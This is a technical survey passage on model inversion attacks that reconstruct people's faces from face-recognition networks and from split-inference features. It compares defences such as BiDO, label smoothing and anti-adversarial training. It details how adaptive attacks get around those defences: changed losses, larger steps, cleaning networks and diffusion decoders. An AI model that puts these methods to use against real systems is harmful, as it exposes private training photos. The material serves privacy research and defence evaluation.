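A batch of four photos, two of Ann and two of Ben, shows which arrangements BiDO prefers. Suppose all four photos look very different from each other, so each is similar only to itself.

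| Arrangement of the features | HSIC with the photos | HSIC with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| All four identical | 0 | 0 |
| All four far apart | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Each person's two identical, Ann and Ben far apart | 0.22 | 0.44 |

BiDO trains a model to lower the value in the middle column and raise the value in the last. Tight, well-separated classes do better on both than four scattered points. Whether they also do better than the first row depends on the weights λ_x and λ_y, because moving Ann and Ben together lowers both values. With enough weight on the labels, BiDO therefore favours the arrangement that positive smoothing produces.

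Yet BiDO hinders the attack. In Peng and colleagues' own tests on CelebA, BiDO reduced the accuracy of a strong generator-based attack by more than 29%, while the model's test accuracy fell by about 6%. In the comparison by Struppek and colleagues on FaceScrub, BiDO reduced attack accuracy from 94.3% to 45.4% and test accuracy from 94.9% to 87.1%. MID reduced attack accuracy only to 92.0%.

If BiDO does produce tight, separated classes in practice, separation alone can't determine how well class reconstruction works. But some of BiDO's protection may come from making the classifier less accurate, since it reduced accuracy more than negative smoothing did and protected less.

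Another test by Struppek and colleagues casts doubt on BiDO's protection. They trained a new classifier on the reconstructed images alone and tested whether it recognised the people in the real training photos. It recognised 61.2% of them after an attack on the ordinary FaceScrub network and 59.3% after an attack on the BiDO network. On CelebA, the score rose slightly with BiDO, from 59.8% to 60.6%. After attacks on the negatively smoothed networks, the scores were only 16.5% and 7.1%. So BiDO made the reconstructions less recognisable to the usual scoring network, but they still contained nearly as much information for telling people apart.

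If HSIC uses a similarity formula of fixed width, shrinking all the features also drives HSIC towards zero without removing any information. The 2026 paper *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* casts further doubt on the measure by describing a version of BiDO that had a lower HSIC but protected the training data less well.

### Fewer directions in the last layer

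Low-rank filtering restricts the last layer instead of penalising dependence. This layer normally multiplies the features by one large weight matrix to get the class scores. The filter replaces that matrix with the product of two smaller ones, so the network first reduces the features to r numbers and then calculates the scores from them.

Suppose a network has 2,048 features and 530 classes, and the filter uses r = 50. The gradient that the attacker's search sends back from the scores is then always a combination of the same 50 directions in the last feature layer. Without the filter, it could combine up to 529 directions. The filter therefore limits the ways the gradient can correct the search.

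The filter also limits between-class separation. In a space with r dimensions, at most r + 1 points can all be equally far from each other, so 530 people can't be equally separated using only 50 numbers. The network therefore can't give every photo the equal score differences that positive smoothing encourages. It can still classify accurately, because the right score only has to be the highest.

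This is a reason to expect poorer guidance, but it does not guarantee it. Fifty precise numbers can hold more than enough information to identify one face among billions. Low rank protects a person only if those numbers store little beyond what is needed to tell the network's classes apart.

### Gradients that point towards realistic faces

Guidance also depends on how the class scores respond to changes in the pixels. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied this response in face recognisers. Realistic faces make up a tiny part of all possible images. The generator can make only certain small changes to a face it has generated, such as a wider nose or a different expression, while most changes to the pixels look like noise.

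If J_G is the table of how each pixel changes with each number in the code, and q is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the pixels, a search step changes the image approximately in the direction

−J_G · J_Gᵀ · q.

The multiplication removes every part of q that the generator can't produce. Generators therefore help the attacker by filtering noise out of the gradient as well as by keeping the image realistic.

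Peng and colleagues define alignment as the length of the part of the gradient that lies along realistic changes, divided by the gradient's full length. It is 1 if the gradient contains only realistic changes. For a random direction it is about √(k/d), where k is the number of realistic directions and d is the number of pixel values, which gives 0.14 when k = 256 and d = 12,288. Ordinary face recognisers scored barely above random, at about 0.15 and 0.18.

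To test whether alignment makes a network more vulnerable, the researchers fine-tuned a face recogniser with an extra reward for alignment. They then attacked the ordinary network and three fine-tuned versions.

| Network | Alignment | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

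From the ordinary network to network B, attack accuracy rose while test accuracy fell, so predictive power as measured by test accuracy can't explain the rise. But attack accuracy rose by less than three points while alignment almost doubled, and it dropped sharply for network C, which Peng and colleagues attribute to that network's poorer recognition of faces. They also found that alignment stayed roughly constant across networks with different test accuracies, so alignment seems to be a separate factor.

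Alignment can change while the separation of real photos stays the same. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the second is always 0 in realistic images. One network computes the score x₁ and another computes x₁ + 10x₂. The two scores are equal for every realistic image, so the classes are equally far apart in both networks. But the second network's gradient is (1, 10), so its alignment is only 0.10.

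A perfect generator would change only x₁, and both networks would steer it equally well. A real generator is trained on other people's photos and may also change x₂ slightly. If it can only move in the direction (1, −0.1), the first network's score rises by 1 per step, while the second network's score changes by 1 − 1 = 0. The second network then can't steer the generator, even though the private photos are as well separated as before.

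An attacker can also improve alignment without changing the network. Peng and colleagues cropped, flipped and rotated each generated face in 50 slightly different ways and averaged the gradients. Averaging tended to cancel the parts of the gradient that varied between versions and preserve the consistent parts. Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, this raised attack accuracy from 81.5% to 93.8%, but the attack took 1.6 times as long. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 86.1% to 91.3%. The target network and its feature distances were the same in both attacks, so the weaker attack's accuracy was an underestimate of how much an attacker could learn from the network.

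## Is class separation the cause of training-data leakage?

The results for label smoothing do not show whether class separation causes the leakage or only accompanies it. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer tested a rival explanation of class reconstruction, that a network leaks because its features depend too closely on its training images. They rejected it after three experiments and proposed another cause. Their results are also relevant to class separation, although they did not set out to study it.

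They used the same attack as Struppek and colleagues. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub's photos of 530 people.

### Lower dependence without lower leakage

Torp and colleagues calculated HSIC, the measure of dependence that BiDO penalises, between the photos and the features after each of the network's four main blocks. They did this for BiDO and for defences that work in other ways, such as transfer learning, which freezes the early layers after training on public images and trains only the later ones on the private photos.

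| Network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC after blocks 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| BiDO, low HSIC | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |
| Transfer learning | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |
| Negative smoothing | 90.6% | 16.0% | 71.6, 72.3, 72.3, 73.6 |

Transfer learning and negative smoothing protected the training data best and left HSIC almost unchanged. BiDO with its usual settings raised HSIC slightly, although its loss penalises HSIC. This is probably because these settings weight the reward for dependence on the label ten times as heavily as the penalty, and features can't depend on the label without depending on the photo. In the earlier example with two photos each of Ann and Ben, these weights favour tight, well-separated classes.

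To lower HSIC, Torp and colleagues removed the label reward and reduced the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.001. HSIC fell sharply in the first three blocks, but attack accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

That rise is weak evidence by itself. HSIC hardly changed in the last block, which is closest to the class scores, and the attack on this version covered only 75 of the 530 people. If attack accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over 75 people has a standard error of about 3 points, so the choice of people could account for the difference. In the smaller ResNet-18, attack accuracy rose from 53.0% to 81.7%, which is too much for the choice of people to explain. But test accuracy also rose, from 88.4% to 94.3%, and more accurate networks generally leak more. The experiment shows that HSIC is a poor guide to leakage. It is weaker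 evidence that dependence on the training images doesn't matter, because HSIC may measure that dependence badly.

### Networks trained on shuffled names

Torp and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that each photo of Ann could carry any of the 530 names. The network learned 99.6% of these labels but labeled 0.1% of new photos correctly, no better than guessing.

Attack accuracy is meaningless here because a class no longer corresponds to a person. The researchers instead used the distance to the nearest training photo in the class. The average was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for the network trained on the true labels. The results for ResNet-18 were almost the same, at 1.251 and 0.781.

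A network that fits 99.6% of its training labels must separate its training classes, at least enough to give the correct class the highest score. The classes are probably also tight, though Torp and colleagues did not measure the within-class spread in their shuffled networks. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) models the last-layer features as if training could place them anywhere, regardless of the images, and finds that each class shrinks to a point and the classes move as far apart as possible. Shuffling the labels makes no difference in this model. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, proved for a three-layer network that the within-class spread nearly vanishes when the training loss and its gradient are both small.

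Class separation can be the same while leakage differs. For example, suppose a photo consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for Ann and −1 for Ben, and the second is 1 in bright light and −1 in dim light.

| Photo | Numbers | True class | Shuffled class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, bright | (1, 1) | A | A |
| Ann, dim | (1, −1) | A | B |
| Ben, bright | (−1, 1) | B | B |
| Ben, dim | (−1, −1) | B | A |

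A network can use x₁ as its feature with the true labels and the product x₁x₂ with the shuffled labels. In both cases the feature is 1 for every photo in class A and −1 for every photo in class B, so the classes are 2 apart and have no spread. An attacker who searches the network trained on true labels for an image with feature 1 finds Ann. In the network trained on shuffled labels, the same search may end at Ann in bright light, Ben in dim light, or (0.5, 2), which is neither person. Separating the training classes is therefore not enough to let an attacker reconstruct a class.

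One objection is that the shuffled classes have no common appearance to recover. A class of 50 photos now shows nearly 50 different people, and the attack searches for a single face to represent them all, so it would fail however much the network had memorised. A different attack might still extract individual photos from the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that memorised photos are safe.

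This reply weakens the conclusion about memorisation, but it doesn't make separation sufficient for leakage. Separated classes can expose a face only if the photos in a class show the same face and the network uses the features they share. A network trained on shuffled labels has to use something else. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) measures class separability layer by layer in such networks and describes the features they use as spurious signals in the input.

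The attacker's generator also produces faces that the network has never seen, and separation of the training photos may not carry over to them. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the classes of a ResNet-18 collapsed for its CIFAR-10 training pictures but not for test pictures. The attack's success should depend on whether the network separates new photos of different people, and the shuffled network's test accuracy shows that it doesn't.

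Shuffled labels may also make the search itself harder. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) examined the regions of image space that a network confidently assigns to each class. These regions had fewer dimensions when the network was trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels than when it was trained on the true labels. A generator can vary a face in only a limited number of ways, so it is more likely to miss a region with fewer dimensions.

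### A face from 1,100 pixels

In the remaining experiment, Torp and colleagues trained a new network on photos with 97.8% of the pixels blanked out, at the same positions in every photo. To choose which pixels to keep, they first placed a layer in front of another network. This layer multiplied each pixel by a trainable weight, and a penalty pushed the weights of dispensable pixels to zero.

| Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
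|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| All pixels, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% |
| 2.2% of the pixels | 91.0% | 59.2% |
| All pixels, transfer learning | 91.1% | 16.3% |

The network whose training stopped early is the fairest comparison, because its test accuracy is almost the same as that of the network with deleted pixels. Deleting the pixels lowered attack accuracy by only four points compared with stopping early. A stronger attack, which also adjusts the generator's intermediate layers, reached 88.6% accuracy on the early-stopped network and 86.0% on the one with deleted pixels.

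Deleting all but 2.2% of the pixels is less drastic than it sounds. A 224 by 224 photo has 50,176 pixels, so about 1,100 remain, slightly more than a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture has. The method also kept the positions that best distinguish people.

Even so, the network never received the other 49,000 pixels. A guarantee based on the Cramér–Rao bound would protect them without limit, but only against an attacker whose estimates are unbiased. This attacker's estimates are biased because they come from a face generator, which fills in plausible skin and hair where the network gives no information. The attacker therefore gets a complete face.

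This result doesn't count against separation as a cause, because the network recognises 91% of new photos and so must still distinguish people. But the result shows that a network can expose a person's appearance even if it never received most of each photo.

### Patterns that people can't see

Torp and colleagues prefer an explanation based on non-robust features. A feature here is a pattern in the input that helps to predict the class, not the vector z that a phone sends to a server. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes non-robust features as highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. An attacker can exploit them to create an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer.

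In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly until a network misclassified them, then relabelled each picture with the mistaken class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary pictures, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary pictures too.

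To see how class separation relates to privacy, suppose that every photo of Ann contains a faint pattern of strength 0.001, and every photo of Ben contains the same pattern with strength −0.001. One network multiplies the pattern's strength by 1,000 to get 1 for Ann and −1 for Ben. Another measures the shape of the face and also gets 1 for Ann and −1 for Ben. The classes are equally far apart in both networks. An attacker can raise the first network's output to 1 just by adding the faint pattern to a photo of any stranger. With the second network, the attacker has to change the visible face until its shape matches Ann's.

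Researchers disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they are less useful than ordinary image features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If a face recogniser's non-robust features respond to the corner of Ann's mouth, they might still reveal part of her face.

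### Rewarding the invisible patterns

To test whether non-robust features protect the training data, Torp and colleagues designed a method that makes a network rely on them, which they call anti-adversarial training. One step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a photo x of Ann and picks another person at random, such as Ben.
2. It looks for a tiny change δ that makes the network more likely to classify the photo as Ben. No pixel may change by more than 0.00015.
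3. It computes L(x, Ann) + λ·L(x + δ, Ben), where L is the classification loss and λ is 0.04.
4. It changes the network's weights to reduce this sum.

The altered photo still looks exactly like Ann, so the network can learn to label it "Ben" only from the invisible change. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches the network to keep labeling the photo "Ann" despite the change.

Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, randomly assigning half to the new loss and half to ordinary training. Average attack accuracy was 84% with ordinary training and 6.5% with the new loss. Reconstructions from the new-loss networks were about as far from the training photos as those from the shuffled networks, but the new-loss networks could still recognise people. The one used in the main comparison had a test accuracy of 93.9%.

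The effect varied with the data, the network and the attack. On CelebA, anti-adversarial training reduced attack accuracy from 49.7% to 4.9%, but a stronger attack still reached 18.8%. With another network, DenseNet-169, the training reduced the stronger attack's accuracy on CelebA from 82.0% to 38.9%. The protection has held up so far on FaceScrub, where *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* reports that adjusting the attack's loss and step size left its accuracy unchanged at 5.8%.

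A stronger reward added little protection. With λ at 0.01, attack accuracy on a sample of 75 people was already down to 9.9%. Raising λ to 0.15 lowered it to 7.1%, while test accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.9%.

The network also becomes very easy to fool. When an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.00001, the ordinary network still classifies 96.0% of photos correctly, while the network used in the main comparison classifies only 11.9% correctly.

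Because the assignment was random, the experiment is good evidence that the added loss term causes the drop in attack accuracy, but it doesn't show how. The term makes the network rely on different patterns, but it also changes the gradients that guide the attacker's search and may change the distances between classes.

### Predicting leakage from robust accuracy

If non-robust features explain the leakage, networks that are easier to fool with tiny changes should leak less. Torp and colleagues tested this with robust accuracy, R(ε), the share of photos that a network still classifies correctly when the worst of four attacks may change each pixel by up to ε. They fitted the equation

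attack accuracy = β₀ + β₁·(test accuracy) + β₂·R(0.0025) + β₃·R(0.0005) + β₄·R(0.00001).

The equation explained about 93% of the variation in attack accuracy (adjusted R² of 0.93). A version that keeps predictions between 0 and 1 reached 0.95 on a comparable scale. The predictions were off by four or five percentage points on average. Test accuracy alone gave an R² of 0.43, and it added almost nothing once robust accuracy was in the equation.

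The equation fits closely, but it has five coefficients and the data cover only 18 networks, from four kinds of training: no defence, MID, BiDO and transfer learning. The estimate of β₂ is 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.9. With the stronger attack as the measure of leakage, R² fell to 0.63 for the linear equation and 0.84 for the other version.

Negative smoothing doesn't fit the equation. Compared with no defence, it lowers the three robust accuracies by 7.4, 13.0 and 5.5 percentage points. With the fitted coefficients, that predicts a drop in attack accuracy of

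2.30 × 7.4 + 0.21 × 13.0 + 0.80 × 5.5 ≈ 24 points,

but the actual drop was 72 points. Torp and colleagues expected such exceptions and had left out defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients. So the equation describes some defences and can't serve as a general law of leakage.

Robust accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how much a network relies on non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights and contain no predictive pattern. A network with many such blind spots would have low robust accuracy even if it recognised people by their visible features.

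### Separation along visible directions

The training method could still affect leakage through separation, if it changes the right kind of separation. In the example with the faint pattern, Ann and Ben are a distance of 2 apart in both networks. Without the pattern in the photos, the distance stays at 2 in the network that relies on face shape but falls to zero in the other. Only separation that remains after the pattern is removed can guide an attacker towards Ann's appearance.

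Robust accuracy can also be seen as a measure of separation, but between inputs instead of feature vectors. It depends on how much a photo's pixels have to change before the network assigns the photo to someone else. In the example, an attacker has to change the face shape by more than 1 to make one network classify Ann's photo as Ben, but has to change the faint pattern by only a little more than 0.001 to do the same in the other. The explanation based on non-robust features is therefore partly a claim about separation too, but it concerns which changes to the image move a photo from one class to another instead of how far apart the classes are in feature space.

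The gradient alignment that Peng and colleagues measured is related, since it also concerns visible changes to a face. But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* found that alignment predicted leakage poorly, with an R² of 0.24 on the networks used to fit the relationship and 0.09 on the others. One reason may be that alignment depends on the generator and on the path the search takes.

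Torp and colleagues did not measure pairwise separation, between-class separation or within-class spread, so it is unknown whether anti-adversarial training moves the classes closer together, spreads them out or leaves the distances unchanged. Someone could measure all three in their ten networks, first on ordinary photos and then on photos blurred or noisy enough to hide the faint patterns. If the distances shrank only on the blurred or noisy photos, that would support the idea that visible separation is a step on the causal path. A stronger test would add a loss that holds visible separation constant during anti-adversarial training. If attack accuracy still fell to 6.5%, the protection would have to come from something other than a change in visible separation.

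None of these experiments tests input reconstruction. In split inference, anti-adversarial training could even make the transmitted features more revealing in some respects, because a network that reacts to changes of 0.00015 must amplify them strongly. The Fisher information argument implies that an attacker could recover those faint patterns more precisely despite noise in the features. Whether this would make the visible photo easier or harder to reconstruct depends on what else the features retain, and this has not been tested.

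## How much protection remains when the attacker adapts?

Suppose the best possible attack on a face recogniser could reconstruct 90 of the 100 people in its training data, and a researcher's attack reconstructs 10. This result shows only that at least 10% of them are exposed. A better attack could raise that minimum, but it doesn't fall when an attack fails. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 10%, it may have removed information about the faces from the network, or it may only have stopped that particular attack from working.

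A defence can easily disrupt an attacker's search without hiding the target face. Suppose the attacker searches along a line of possible faces, numbered by v, and Ann's face is at v = 10. In an ordinary network, the score for Ann rises steadily up to that point. A defence adds a narrow dip in the score at every whole number below 10. A search that starts at 0.5 stops at the edge of the first dip if it moves in steps of 0.1, but passes over all the dips if it moves in steps of 1. The highest score is still at 10, so the defence has hidden nothing from an attacker who uses the larger steps.

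### A different loss and a larger step

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested whether this happens in class reconstruction. They compared 13 kinds of target network: one with no defence, nine with methods meant to change leakage, one trained with Mixup, and two with ordinary adversarial training at different strengths. With two architectures and two collections of faces, there were 52 networks. Without changing the networks or the image generator, they ran the standard attack, which Struppek and colleagues had also used, and two versions with a different loss and a step size ten times as large. Each attack targeted 100 people.

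The attacker's loss matters because its gradient can become very small. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient for the target person's score is only −0.0001 once the network's probability for that person reaches 99.99%. One of the modified attacks applies negative smoothing to the loss, which makes the gradient at the same probability about −0.05, or 500 times as large, and prevents it from ever vanishing.

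Fading gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the standard attack already uses a loss designed to avoid them. The other modified attack uses ordinary cross-entropy, but it also did much better against negative smoothing than the standard attack did. Smith and colleagues always changed the loss and the step size together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

The table gives attack accuracy for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. "Strongest" means the most successful of the three attacks on each network. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower attack accuracy is than for the undefended network.

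| Training | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Reduction, standard | Reduction, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | – | – |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 7 | 9 |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 34 | 6 |
| Random erasing | 45.6% | 70.4% | 37 | 27 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 42 | 10 |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 43 | 38 |
| Transfer learning | 15.1% | 45.9% | 67 | 51 |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 72 | 28 |
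| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 77 | 91 |

Trap-MID trains the network to associate a hidden pattern with each person, so that the attacker's search finds the pattern instead of the face. When the attacker used a different loss and larger steps, the search mostly avoided the pattern. Mixup had looked like the best protection in most of the tests in *Confidently Wrong*, but it also lost nearly all of its advantage. Transfer learning kept three quarters of its advantage, and BiDO had little advantage to begin with.

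The result for negative smoothing changes the case for class separation. Struppek and colleagues had attributed negative smoothing's protection to overlapping classes and unstable gradients. But most of that protection disappeared when the attacker changed the search, even though the network and its feature distances stayed the same. The network evidently still contained most of the information the attacker needed. Struppek and colleagues had tried other losses and step sizes against negative smoothing, but not this combination, so even a careful search for a better attack can miss one.

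The results were different on CelebA, the other face collection. Against ResNet-152 networks trained on it, the strongest attack reached 69.5% with no defence, up from 45.9%, but only 35.9% with negative smoothing, up from 34.0%. Negative smoothing may protect better on CelebA, or researchers may not yet have found an attack that works against it there.

The same changes do not improve every attack. Smith and colleagues also applied them to IF-GMI, which adjusts the generator's internal layers as well as its input code. Attack accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2% against negative smoothing but fell for most other networks. Without any changes, IF-GMI reached 93.5% against BiDO, higher than any result for that defence in the table. Each attack's accuracy is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, so a defence should be judged by the highest one.

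### Two evaluators, one set of faces

This reasoning assumes that every reconstruction counted as a success actually resembles the target. A separate classifier, the evaluator, measures attack accuracy, and if it accepts faces that don't look like the target, the measured accuracy can be higher than the true leakage.

Smith and colleagues scored the same images with two evaluators of the same design. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which makes it rely more on visible facial structure. On real FaceScrub photos they were similarly accurate, at 96.9% and 93.3%. On reconstructions from the standard attack they disagreed sharply:

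| Target network | Ordinary evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Negative smoothing | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The undefended network leaks about twice as much as the one with strong adversarial training when scored by the ordinary evaluator, but half as much when scored by the other. The two networks were close on a third measure, the average distance to the nearest real photos of the target according to a separate face-recognition network, which was 0.81 for the undefended network and 0.85 for the other. Neither evaluator is definitive, and a ranking of defences that depends on which one a researcher picks is little help to someone choosing a defence.

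In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual evaluator is far too lenient. It is trained on the same private photos and for the same task as the target network, so both can misidentify the same image. For a more independent evaluation, they used Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts images. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photos and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person.

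In one test against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, the usual evaluator accepted 91.4% of the reconstructions, while Gemini accepted 28.4%. Across 27 combinations of attack, network and data, Gemini always accepted fewer than 80% of the reconstructions, and the usual evaluator accepted up to 99% of the images that Gemini had rejected.

When Ho and colleagues gave the usual evaluator ordinary photos of strangers, each paired with a random FaceScrub name, it accepted only 0.9% of them, compared with 89% of the failed reconstructions. The attack must therefore have put something into those reconstructions that classifiers respond to but Gemini doesn't recognise as the person, possibly the non-robust features that Torp and colleagues studied.

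On real photos, Gemini recognised 94% of true matches and wrongly accepted 4% of false ones. With reconstructions, it may reject a slightly distorted face that a friend of the person would recognise, so the true rate in the ResNet-18 test could be well above 28%.

The other measures suggest that the modified attacks produced faces closer to the right people, and that their gains were not just a result of lenient scoring. For negative smoothing on FaceScrub, the adversarially trained evaluator's score rose from 6.9% to 47.6%. The average distance to the real photos fell from 1.22 to 0.80, about the same as for the undefended network under the standard attack. However, 69.2% may still overstate how many of the faces a person would recognise.

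### Robustness as a predictor of leakage

Torp and colleagues predicted leakage from test accuracy and robust accuracy, but left out defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients. Smith and colleagues suspected that these defences looked like exceptions only because the attack had failed. They fitted the same kind of equation to 16 networks trained with no defence or with MID, BiDO or transfer learning, and used it to predict leakage for 32 networks trained in eight other ways. They left anti-adversarial training out of both groups because it deliberately lowers robust accuracy.

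Pseudo-R² measures how well the predictions fit, with 1 for a perfect fit. The typical error is in percentage points of attack accuracy.

| Coefficients | Attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Torp and colleagues | Standard | Ordinary | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| Refitted | Standard | Ordinary | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Refitted | Strongest | Ordinary | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Refitted | Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.701 | 16.4 |
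| Refitted | Strongest | Adversarially trained | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Two thirds of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740 came from refitting the coefficients, before any change to the attack or the evaluator. The rise is therefore weaker support than it appears for the idea that networks leak more when they are harder to fool. However, the improved attack and the second evaluator almost halved the typical error, from 28.1 to 15.6 points.

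Part of this agreement may come from the choice of evaluator. Eight of the 32 networks were adversarially trained, as was the second evaluator, which may respond especially well to faces reconstructed from similar networks. A judge unrelated to either, such as Gemini, would give a cleaner test. Even in the best case, an error of 16 points is too large for robust accuracy to replace an attack on a particular network. Smith and colleagues did not measure feature distances, so their results can't show whether between-class separation predicts leakage better or worse than robustness does.

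### Cleaning protected features

In split inference, a defence may remove a photo's information from the features or only make it harder to decode. In *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (2022), Yang, Li and colleagues trained a network to undo the defence before decoding. The attacker first trains a substitute classifier without any defence, then runs the same photos through both networks to get protected features from the victim's network and clean features from the substitute. A cleaning network learns to turn the protected features into clean ones, while a decoder learns to reconstruct the photo from the cleaned features.

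The test used faces from CelebA and a ResNet-50 whose training had included a simulated attacker. Without the defence, an ordinary decoder reached an SSIM of 0.785 at the earliest cut. The defence lowered this to 0.370, but adding cleaning to the decoder raised it to 0.618, recovering about 60% of the apparent loss. Cleaning also raised SSIM from 0.289 to 0.500 against added noise, and from 0.416 to 0.591 when the phone randomly dropped 90% of the features.

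Both attacks received the same protected features, so those features contained information that the ordinary decoder had failed to use. Clean features were a better training target for the attacker than pixels alone.

Depth was harder for the attacker to overcome. After the last convolutional block and its averaging step, cleaning raised SSIM only from 0.405 to 0.420, and one layer later it made no difference. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker about 81,000 photos similar to the victim's, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the failure, although a better image prior might still have helped.

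### Diffusion and flow decoders

Newer attacks use better priors, such as diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. In *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for the starting noise whose picture produces the observed features. They also used 4,096 pairs of images and features to train a version that needs no access to the attacked model's weights. The table gives SSIM for ImageNet photos at three cuts through ResNet-50.

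| Cut | Search over pixels | Search with diffusion model | Trained decoder with diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Layer 24 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Layer 36 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The search with a diffusion model produced a close match to the input from the features at layer 36. A researcher who had tried only the pixel search on the same features would have concluded that the layer protects the input almost completely.

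At layer 48 the diffusion search failed as well, with an SSIM of 0.03. When Zhang and colleagues gave the generator a short description of the background, such as "blue sky", SSIM rose to 0.54. They had chosen photos with simple backgrounds, so much of that gain came from the description rather than from the features. A strong prior can therefore make features look more revealing than they are.

The attack in *What Your Features Reveal* translates features into a generator's internal code, then corrects this rough code with a flow model that has learned the direction in which such codes differ from those of real photos. The paper reports results on 1,000 ImageNet photos for one cut in each of ResNet-50's four main blocks. Each cut comes after the block's third unit, which is the last unit only in blocks 1 and 4. The paper scores reconstructions on whether a classifier identifies the correct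 object, and on whether a language model finds the same main object in descriptions of the original and the reconstruction.

| Cut in | PSNR | Classifier names the right object | Language model finds the same object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Block 2 | 29.7 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Block 3 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Block 4 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

The attack needed little data. After block 4, cutting the training set from 4,096 pairs to 128 lowered PSNR from 20.3 to 19.0 and the classifier's score from 36.8% to 27.7%. An attacker who can query the phone's layers a few hundred times may therefore have enough data.

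The choice of measure matters even more here than the amount of data. Without the flow correction, PSNR after block 4 was 20.4, about the same as with it, but the classifier named the right object in only 4.4% of the reconstructions. A researcher who reported only PSNR would see no benefit from the correction. But the features after the last block mainly encode the class, so a reconstruction can show the right kind of object without recovering the individual photo, and the classifier's score doesn't distinguish such a reconstruction from one that does recover the photo.

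The flow decoder also worked on protected features. After block 1, the classifier's score was 62.2% against noise combined with NoPeek and 59.0% against DISCO, compared with 71.3% without a defence. An older attack, which searches over pixels, scored 0.0% and 0.1% against the same defences, so testing with it alone would have made both look perfect.

These attacks on ResNet-50 used ordinary photos at a realistic size. For faces, *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* reports a search that adjusts a face generator block by block, first the overall face and then the details. Against a ResNet-18 that classified photos of 64 by 64 pixels, SSIM was 0.945 at an early cut and 0.697 at the latest of three. Against a ResNet-152 with photos of 224 by 224 pixels, and a generator trained on a different collection of faces, SSIM was 0.711 and 0.560. The second test used larger photos, a deeper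 network and less similar training data, so the drop can't be attributed to photo size alone.

Of the defences tested here, one from that study is the most similar to a consistency loss. It uses a Siamese network, which processes two inputs with the same layers and compares their features during training. At the early cut, the defence lowered SSIM only from 0.945 to 0.929. PSNR fell from 33.1 to 29.1, which means the squared pixel error grew by a factor of about 2.5, but from a very low level. The Siamese loss had a small weight in this test. A larger weight might have given more protection but reduced accuracy further.

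### Can a decoder expand the distances that MixCon squeezes?

With β = 10⁻⁴, MixCon is meant to bring the features of different classes about 14 times closer together. A trained decoder can learn to subtract the average feature vector and magnify what remains. A neural network can easily magnify its input 14-fold because its weights can take almost any size.

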